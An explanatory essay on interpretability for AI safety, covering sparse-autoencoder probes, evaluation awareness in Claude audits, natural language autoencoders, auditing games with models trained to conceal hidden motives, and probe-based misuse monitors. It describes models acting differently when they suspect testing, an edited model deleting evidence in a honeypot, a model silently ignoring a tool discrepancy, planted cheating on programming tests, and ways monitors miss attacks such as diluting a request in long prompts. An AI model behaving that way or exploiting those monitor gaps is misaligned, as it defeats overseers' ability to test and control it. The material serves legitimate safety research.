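In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, because any single task could be a bad match for SAEs. The tasks ranged from recognising basketball players by name to telling whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They imitated an engineer who tries several methods and keeps the best. For each task, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations, chose one by its score on validation data, and measured it on separate test data. Then they repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the options. The difference between the two test scores is the benefit of having SAE probes as an option.

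With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. An extra option can make results worse because a method sometimes does well on the validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways they thought would favour SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and mislabelled up to half of the examples. None of these changes gave the SAE probes a consistent advantage.

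The researchers also tried eight tasks in which the test data differed from the training data, and plain probes usually held up better. In one task, which was to detect the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 when they translated the texts into French, because the feature was not active on the French phrase. The feature's label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation.

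In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used a whole text instead of only its last token. Kantamneni and colleagues then tested whole-text SAE probes of their own, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. These probes briefly looked promising, because the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

But the baseline was still using only the last token. A plain probe can learn to use the whole text as well, if it also learns which tokens to pay attention to:

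$$\text{score} = \sum_t w_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $v$ is the direction that detects the property, and $q$ is a second learned direction that sets each token's weight. Suppose a text has three tokens, with readings of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 along $v$ and 0, 0 and 3 along $q$. The third token gets about 91% of the weight, so the score is 0.83, compared with 0.4 for a simple average. When Kantamneni and colleagues added this probe to the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

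The SAEs were the same for the last two figures. A paper that stopped at 19.6% would have reported a real measurement, but most of the gain came from reading the whole text. Kantamneni and Engels write in the LessWrong post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that their promising results kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a good baseline. They had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, which makes the negative result more convincing.

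### Why reconstruction was a poor guide

Before these tests, researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team, which had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, concluded that this had been a mistake. The team thought it would have progressed faster with proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks where success would be evidence of progress on the real goal. Reconstruction error was hard to interpret because nobody knew how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful. The harmful-request test had a clear result, which contributed to the team's decision to make SAE research a lower priority.

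Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs generally reconstruct activations better, but the improvement in probing was too small to distinguish from noise. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though the SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct data well with mostly the wrong features.

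A proxy task can also mislead. A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's post argued that even an ideal SAE, with no error and a clear meaning for every feature, might lose to simpler methods at probing, although it would be enormously valuable for working out how a model computes its answers. Someone replied that the results do matter little to a person who wants SAEs only to discover features, but that SAEs are much less useful in practice if they capture the model's own concepts and not the ones people care about.

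### Finding what nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues give the best defence of SAEs in the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025). They argue that SAEs should be expected to lose in AxBench and the probing studies, because in both, someone names a concept first and then asks a method to detect it or add it. An SAE's copy of an activation cannot contain more information than the original, so someone with enough labelled examples has little to gain from using the copy. And developers have trained language models to follow prompts, so a prompt is a natural way to add a concept.

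A plain probe is useful only if the researcher can say what it should look for. Suppose a newspaper wants to know what makes people click on headlines. A researcher can run the headlines through an SAE, find the features that best predict clicks, label them, and check the labels on fresh headlines. Earlier work of this kind, summarised in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), found that mentions of surprise or shock predicted more engagement with news, and that mentions of food safety predicted lower restaurant ratings. These are ordinary ideas. Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean only that the researcher could not have named the answer beforehand.

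The same approach can reveal differences between models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used SAE features to propose how one model's replies differ from another's. One proposed difference, which few people would have thought to test for, was that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B produced more garbled special characters than a Qwen model.

Peng and colleagues drew their distinction partly by sorting existing results, so it needs a separate test. *Model Directions, Not Words* (July 2025) provides one on a discovery task, topic modeling. Topic models search a collection of documents for themes that nobody has specified, usually by looking at which words occur together. The paper introduces topic models that use SAE features instead of words and compares them with existing methods. The new models did about as well on standard benchmarks and significantly better on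 collections of short or abstract texts, according to the paper's judge of topic quality.

Kantamneni and colleagues' results on faulty datasets are less favourable to SAEs. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, an SAE feature that was active on punctuation separated the two classes well. This led the researchers to notice that the AI texts happened to end more often in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They then ran a plain probe on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and saw that it was most active on punctuation, so they could have reached the same conclusion without an SAE.

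That comparison is a little unfair to the SAE, because the researchers already knew there was something to find when they tried the simpler method. They concede in their post that the SAE made the work much easier, and that the plain probe might miss an accidental pattern that was only the second or third most important. Google DeepMind's team said that with plain probes alone, it might never have noticed the question-mark problem it discovered. A fair test of discovery would give each method to separate researchers who don't know the answer, and give them all the same amount of time.

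A further limitation for safety work is that most of these discoveries are about texts, and the model whose activations the SAE reads is only a tool for studying them. Smith and colleagues point out that someone could use an SAE on Gemma 2 to check data intended for a larger model. Finding an unexpected pattern in a dataset is useful, but it is much weaker evidence that SAEs can find an unexpected goal in a model.

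Anthropic's researchers use SAEs on their own models. Der and colleagues say that they typically start from transcripts of worrying behaviour, look for the important active features, and find signs of more general tendencies, such as distress or awareness of being tested. They can then use those features as probes to monitor other transcripts. But once the researchers have identified a concept, they can also collect examples of it and train a plain probe. On the evidence from AxBench and Google DeepMind, that probe would probably detect the concept better than the original feature.

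## Audits of models before release

Before a release, auditors look for bad behaviour that nobody has described yet, so they can't collect examples of it and train a probe. Most audits begin with behavioural tests, in which testers put the model in an invented situation where it could do something harmful and read what it does. The result is useful only if the model would do the same in a real situation, which is doubtful if it can detect that the situation is invented. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it.

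### Claude Sonnet 4.5

According to Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, auditing agents tested the model by acting out variants of about 400 scenarios, and its score for misaligned behaviour was less than half that of Claude Sonnet 4, previously the company's best-scoring model. Anthropic also used 100 "honeypots", scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them, and Sonnet 4.5 in none.

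Sonnet 4.5 also remarked that the scenario looked like a test in over 80% of the honeypots, and it called out or refused the scenario in about 13% of the audit transcripts. Anthropic had noticed that models rarely do harm after such a remark. It could have discarded those transcripts and scored the rest, but a model might suspect a test without writing so, which would make the remaining transcripts misleading too. Outputs alone can't show whether this has happened, so researchers examined the model's activations.

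The researchers first looked for what had changed during post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They trained an SAE on one saved version of the model and used it to compare an early version with the final one. On the honeypots, the largest increase in activity was in a feature that responds to fake or suspicious content. Features for fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety had also become more active on some of the alignment tests, but very little had changed on ordinary documents. For the honeypots, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests could not have caused the increase.

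Next, they collected 14 directions that might carry evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features. The other four were differences between the activations on paired prompts, such as one about an AI undergoing testing and one about an AI talking with a user. In each experiment they subtracted a direction $d$ from the activation $x$ at every token:

$$x' = x - c\,d$$

If the strength $c$ is too small, it has no effect, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. The researchers chose the values by trial and error and excluded garbled answers.

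| Model, on 100 honeypots | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unedited | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 minus a random SAE feature (ten tried) | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 minus an evaluation-awareness direction | mostly 0–5%, at most 8–9% |
| Sonnet 4, unedited | about 11% |

Misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8% with the most effective direction on the honeypots. Short accounts of this case cite that figure, but it is the best of 14 attempts on one set of tests. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the most effective directions produced misbehaviour only a few per cent of the time. On a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero.

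Subtracting random features as a control somewhat reduced the remarks about tests but never led to misbehaviour. The control matches the ten chosen features well, because the researchers scaled both groups to the same size, but it matches the four paired-prompt directions less well, because they scaled those separately.

In one honeypot, the model plays a company assistant that has been leaking the company's techniques to students. A maintenance window gives it a chance to delete the evidence without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 refused and did not mention a test. After the researchers subtracted one of the testing directions, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that an unstated suspicion of being tested contributed to the refusal. But the edited model deleted the files without any written deliberation, which is unusual, and Anthropic concedes that the edit may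 simply have made it reason worse.

A direction may also mix "this is a test" with "behave well", so that subtracting it weakens both. Anthropic considers this less likely, because neither the paired prompts nor the features refer to good or bad conduct. A check that involved no editing gave only weak support, since the activity of four of the features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance among 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model.

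Anthropic found no evidence that the model was deliberately deceiving its testers. The edited model mostly complied with harmful instructions and did not pursue aims of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. This is less worrying than deception, but it distorts the test results in the same way.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and does not say that the steering results affected the decision. The results gave it little reason to delay, since even the worst edited version misbehaved no more than Sonnet 4, which was already on the market. By the strict definition, the finding was not actionable for the release. The test was still worth running because the results could have been worse. With an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, some of the same edits raised misbehaviour on the honeypots above Sonnet 4's rate.

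After early signs of evaluation awareness, Anthropic changed the audit by adding another model that rejected unrealistic messages before they reached Sonnet 4.5. This reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and increased measured misbehaviour by about 5%. The remarks in the transcripts would have been reason enough to add the filter. Similar remarks by Claude Haiku 4.5 were enough to affect what Anthropic later reported about that model. In a passage of the system card that Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic declines to report full results for a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model so often wrote that it was in a test.

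The problem persists in newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and its activations seem to mostly distinguish tests from real use, though Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on its behaviour.

### Turning activations into text

Researchers can use steering only to test a suspicion they already have. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in words, so researchers don't have to choose a concept first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three Claude models.

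An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. If $h$ is the original activation and $\hat{h}(z)$ the copy rebuilt from the description $z$, the verbaliser's reward is

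$$r = -\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

In each round of training, the verbaliser describes a batch of activations, and the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations more accurately from those descriptions. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small reconstruction errors. A separate penalty limits how far the descriptions drift from ordinary language.

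The training doesn't work from scratch, because a model has never received one of its own inner activations in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to read the beginning of a text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The NLA thus begins by imitating Opus's guesses about another model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

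Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured reconstruction on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. NLAs scored 0.3–0.4 after preliminary training and 0.6–0.8 after full training. As with SAEs, good reconstruction doesn't show that the descriptions are informative. The researchers also tested whether the descriptions revealed facts that the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation when the context implied it, and found that the descriptions did this better as training progressed.

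The two copies might also have developed a private code, in which descriptions look like English but carry information in, for example, the order of the paragraphs. To check, the researchers shuffled the points, paraphrased them or translated them into French. The reconstructor did nearly as well with the altered descriptions, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

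Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions contain false claims about the input at a rate they call "substantial", which stayed roughly flat throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA produced a description that included a chronicle the passage didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check these claims against the passage, but they have no such record of what a model was thinking, so these patterns are less certain to hold for claims about a model's thoughts.

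### What NLAs added to the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In NLA descriptions of these conversations, the language appeared well before the model began to write in it. In one case, "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they searched the training data and found such examples.

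This is a good example of a finding that leads to specific faulty data, in this case English prompts with answers in other languages. A search for such mismatches would have found the same data without an NLA, but someone would have had to think of running it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report what Anthropic did with the faulty examples.

In another case, testers asked Opus 4.6 for a sum whose answer was 491, having rigged its code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it used the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the claim that the model relied on an answer it had already calculated. The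 finding affects how an auditor should describe the behaviour, but the researchers report no decision based on it.

They then studied evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 more systematically, on 16 evaluations. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses, produced an NLA description of each, and had a grading model check the descriptions for signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. They flagged a transcript if any description showed such signs. For comparison, they applied the same method to 50 transcripts of Anthropic employees' coding sessions. It flagged two (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

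The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never said that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a companion article, reports rates of 26% for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, and 16% for tests of destructive actions while coding, compared with under 1% for conversations on claude.ai.

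These percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test. With 50 descriptions per transcript, rare mistakes add up. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would flag

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

of transcripts. The method can also miss things. If signs of suspicion appeared at only 20 of a response's 5,000 tokens, a sample of 50 would include one of them only about 18% of the time. In the blackmail evaluation, the NLA method actually found evaluation awareness less often than the model stated it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only for comparisons.

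Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked their measure of whether a model thinks it is being tested by changing how test-like the situation was and seeing whether the score changed as expected. Ordinary use produced lower scores than most evaluations. Adding a testing direction to the model's activations raised the score on all six evaluations tested, and subtracting it lowered the score. The researchers also had Claude rewrite prompts from 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, an exam question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. The scores fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

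The steering result is the weakest of these confirmations. It shows that an NLA can detect a concept after someone has inserted it, which doesn't establish that the concept was there before. The realistic rewrites avoid this problem, but an NLA might respond to the style of an exam question even if that style made no difference to the model. The verbaliser is a full language model and could infer more from an activation than the original model did.

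A simpler method would be to show the model the transcript afterwards and ask whether it came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work too, as might a probe. They prefer NLAs to asking the model because it could answer dishonestly, or could notice clues on a second reading that it had missed the first time. Those are reasonable arguments, but a comparison of the methods on the same transcripts would be more convincing.

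Anthropic says it used NLAs in the audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Neither the paper nor the companion article says that the results changed a decision to release a model. The researchers plan to include NLA checks for unstated evaluation awareness in future audits.

Another Anthropic method, the J-lens, looks for concepts that a model could put into words, even if it doesn't. Once "France" is active in what Anthropic calls the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it could still hold normal conversations but lost its more complex reasoning abilities. This suggests that an elaborate plan to deceive an auditor would be more likely to appear in the J-space than an automatic habit such as flattery. But these results are about how Claude reasons and don't bear on a decision about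 any particular model. To use the J-lens in an audit, researchers would also have to show that a word such as "test" in the J-space affects what the model does.

### A game with a known answer

Nobody knows what the audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 missed, because there was no list of the models' actual faults to compare the findings against. To measure how well auditors find faults, researchers can plant one in a model and ask people who don't know about it to find it.

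In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game with the model described earlier that had learned to exploit biases in reward models. They had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 such biases, then taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal its reasons. Auditors might easily notice that the model put chocolate in recipes, but to win they had to discover why. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded.

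A game with people is hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards, so Bricken and colleagues replaced the players with AI agents. Their agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same documents as the faulty model, but failed with an SAE whose training data did not include those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE was mainly a complicated way to search for the documents that revealed the fault. That is less useful in a real audit, where such documents may not exist.

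Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their own version of the audit, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents as auditors. Without access to the training data, the agents found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. An SAE did not reliably help. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the NLA descriptions of the response, which identified the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

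The improvement is large, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. If a company ran ten agents, each with an independent 12% chance of producing a correct report, there would be a 72% chance of getting at least one correct report. Someone would then have to pick it out from about nine wrong ones without knowing the right answer.

It is also unclear how much of the information came from the activations. The NLA began as a copy of the faulty model, which had been trained on text about the invented study, so some of its output may have come from its own weights. The grading may have slightly favoured NLAs too, because the researchers changed it after finding that an earlier scheme gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals.

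A simple text search was sometimes better. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately, and an NLA gave them no advantage. An NLA did help agents with access to all the training data. These agents did worse than the first group because they mostly searched the data from the later stages, where they expected to find the cause of a fault.

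### AuditBench

The auditing game uses a single faulty model, so a tool might succeed because of some peculiarity of that model. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 faulty models, all versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained four models for each of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests.

Half of the versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. To teach concealment, the researchers trained some versions to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the rest with a stricter method that also penalised confessions.

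The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most experiments it also had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. This criterion is generous, because a real auditor with ten theories still has to find out which is true. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

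| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | black-box | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with prompts from a helper model | black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | black-box | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with a helper | black-box | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without a helper | black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
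| Summaries of tests by another auditing agent | black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

With the three best tools, the agent prompts the model to continue plain text outside a conversation, write the user's side of a conversation, or complete an answer that someone else has started. One of the planted behaviours was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When models with this behaviour wrote the user's side, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried saying that it worked at Anthropic, and it identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions trained by the milder method to conceal it. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

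White-box tools did help with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On these models, five white-box tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. Raw text completion with a helper reached 86.6%, perhaps partly because completing text brings back the documents the models learned from. An auditor might not have that advantage with a real fault.

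The SAE's best result was on the model that was skeptical of AI regulation. On one version of that model, it raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 runs to 8, because features about AI governance prompted the agent to ask about policy. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two black-box tools, and in 14 with a white-box tool called an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

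### Clues that the agent did not use

Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers examined their output directly, but did not help the agent. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. The hint was much easier for the researchers to recognise because they already knew how the model cheated.

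Black-box tools had the same problem. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The other auditing agent's summaries described this, but the investigating agent mistook it for flattery. In two-thirds of the runs where it could use raw text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it.

Honesty steering made the agent perform worse because the steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agent spent its time investigating these confessions. A careful human might have dismissed them. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between good evidence and successful audits may narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model.

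None of the benchmark's 56 models was intended for release, so the results can help an audit team choose tools but cannot show that a finding changed a release. The results so far support using the unusual prompting methods, with white-box tools as a supplement, though this advice depends on the kind of fault the team is looking for. On the models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training against confessing, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 extra tools than with ordinary chat, and the best tool raised its success rate by only 2.1 percentage points. The researchers don't know which of their models a faulty frontier model would most resemble.

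## Monitoring deployed models through their activations

Auditors finish most of their work before a model's release. Afterwards, millions of people send the model requests that no auditor tried, and a few of them want help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but the models sometimes comply anyway, so developers also run monitors that check the traffic and can block a response. Monitoring is probably where interpretability has come closest to routine use. In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published an account of a monitor that uses probes.

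### From activations to a flag

Google DeepMind's researchers explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* how they built a probe for prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. As Gemini 2.5 Flash processes a prompt, it computes a list of activations for each token at every layer, and the researchers use one layer from the middle of the model. If $x_t$ is the list for token $t$, the simplest probe gives that token a score, with the same arithmetic as the "cat direction" in the first section, and averages the scores over all $n$ tokens:

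$$s_t = w \cdot x_t + b, \qquad S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t$$

Training sets the direction $w$ and the constant $b$ so that attacks score high and harmless prompts score low. If the score $S$ is above a threshold, the monitor flags the prompt, and the company can block it or examine it more closely.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent people. Google DeepMind's researchers chose theirs by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare. They counted a false alarm on a harmless security question, such as how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax happened, less than half as heavily as a missed attack.

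*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its own monitor, estimates how much computation a probe needs, using the open model Gemma 3 27B as an example. A probe on all the model's layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate model, with 4 billion parameters, would need about 8 billion operations to read the same token, or roughly 21,000 times as many. However, the probe must run while the model does, unless the company pays to store the activations.

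### Long conversations

Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens can hide a harmful request in a long prompt. If someone puts a harmful request of 100 tokens, each scoring 5, in 900,000 tokens of harmless code, each scoring −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. When Google DeepMind's researchers tested a simple averaging probe on attacks in very long prompts, it missed 99% of them.

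Using the highest score instead of the average causes more false alarms on long prompts, because each extra token is another chance to trigger one. If each token independently has a one-in-ten-million chance of scoring too high by accident, a harmless prompt of 500 tokens will set off the monitor 0.005% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 9% of the time. One probe in the study, which used the highest point of a short running average, missed under 2% of the long attacks but flagged 14% of long harmless prompts.

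The probe the researchers selected for Google DeepMind's monitor slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes a weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest result. The weights come from a slightly more complex version of the attention probe in the section on simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues had used that probe as a baseline, and sparse autoencoders looked worse against it. Without the windows, the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks.

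Training on long prompts also works, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe learned only from short ones.

| | Simple average | Highest running average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Short, ordinary | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long, ordinary | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Conversations about security | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
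| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Spread over several turns | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Adapted by another AI model | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The last column shows the obvious alternative to a probe, a full language model (Flash) instructed to read the prompt and decide. The selected probe did slightly worse than Flash on the combined measure but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. It was better on long attacks and on harmless conversations about security, but clearly worse on attacks that another AI model had adapted. Every test set differed in some way from the training data, which makes the figures a more believable guide to real use, though many of the error bars are wide.

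Anthropic's probe uses the activations of every layer to check Claude's answer for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It runs as Claude writes, so it can stop a dangerous answer partway through. Training it is awkward because the labels apply only to whole conversations. If the same harmless opening leads to a dangerous answer in one example and a safe answer in another, ordinary training pushes the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm during the opening.

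Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting each position's share of the training error. They first average the scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a refusal. One score of 8 and fifteen of −1, for example, average only −0.44. They then weight each position by $e^{\bar{s}_t}$, where $\bar{s}_t$ is that average. A position with an average of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with an average of −4. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm brings a large one.

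### When almost every request is harmless

Even a very accurate probe can be wrong about most of the requests it flags. In a hypothetical example, a company receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its probe catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A second classifier, which uses more compute, then checks the flagged requests and keeps the flag on 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

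| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| After the probe | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | 855 | about 1,000 | 46% |

If the company blocked everything the probe flagged, it would block about 111 innocent requests for each harmful one. Among the requests still flagged after the second stage, the numbers of innocent and harmful ones are nearly equal. If a person needs five minutes to check a request, checking these would take about 155 hours of staff time a day, which a large company could afford.

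The company could also skip the probe and run the second stage on all the traffic. The second stage would then catch 950 harmful requests instead of 855, but it would flag a million harmless ones and process about 1,000 times as many requests.

The 1% in the example is optimistic, because the harmless requests that reach the second stage already looked harmful to the probe and are likely to be difficult for a second classifier too. In Google DeepMind's tests, Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of short harmless questions about security. If the second stage kept 14% of the harmless requests, about 14,000 would remain, and only 6% of the final flags would be correct. The 0.1% for the probe is also optimistic. Google DeepMind's selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts at its chosen threshold, which would be 700,000 of the example's 100 million daily requests.

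### The two-stage systems at Google and Anthropic

A cascade passes suspect cases from a cheap classifier to a better one. Google DeepMind's cascade starts with a probe. It lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above a higher one, and leaves the cases in between to Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, and a cascade could beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The confidence intervals overlap at most settings, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

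These results informed the deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. This fits the first section's definition of an actionable finding fairly well, since Google used what its researchers had learned about reading activations to change a product. However, the error rates above come from test sets and don't measure how many attacks the deployed probes stop.

Anthropic's cascade works differently. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as text, and the system combines the two scores:

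$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, so the classifier can overrule the probe.

Keeping the probe's score in the second stage helps because the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to get past Anthropic's safeguards, the probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, and the two together did much better than either. The Haiku classifier's scores also agreed less with the probe's than with another text classifier's. These results are some evidence that activations contain information that a reader of the text misses. Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the test didn't measure how the probe handles longer inputs. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

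For a month from 1 December 2025, Anthropic ran the cascade in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, scoring real requests without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the cascade would have refused 0.05%. The shadow deployment doesn't show that the system was already blocking users' requests, although Cunningham and colleagues describe it as guarding Sonnet 4.5.

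Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% increase in refusals that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported for Anthropic's first system of this kind. This overstates the progress. The older figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. When they tested the older design themselves, its refusal rate was 0.073%.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
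|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The third column counts attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Red-teamers recruited by Anthropic found one such attack in 198,000 attempts against the version with a probe and five in 569,000 against the version without. At the second rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 on average, with a 48% chance of one or none, so the result can't show that the probe made the system harder to beat. The version with the probe also refused slightly more traffic than the version with two text classifiers. The probe clearly cut the compute required by a factor of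 eight, without an obvious loss of protection.

A developer may not run even a good monitor if it is too expensive. The first system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If that estimate still applies to the older design in the table, the new system adds less than 1%.

### When written reasoning shows less

Both of these monitors look for harmful requests from users. Developers also need to notice when the model itself misbehaves, which they have done partly by reading its chain of thought. OpenAI and Anthropic now report that the chain of thought is becoming less informative.

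In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a "substantial" fall in how well the model's chain of thought can be monitored, according to a passage quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). One test measured whether the model could change its written reasoning when instructed to. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases where the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

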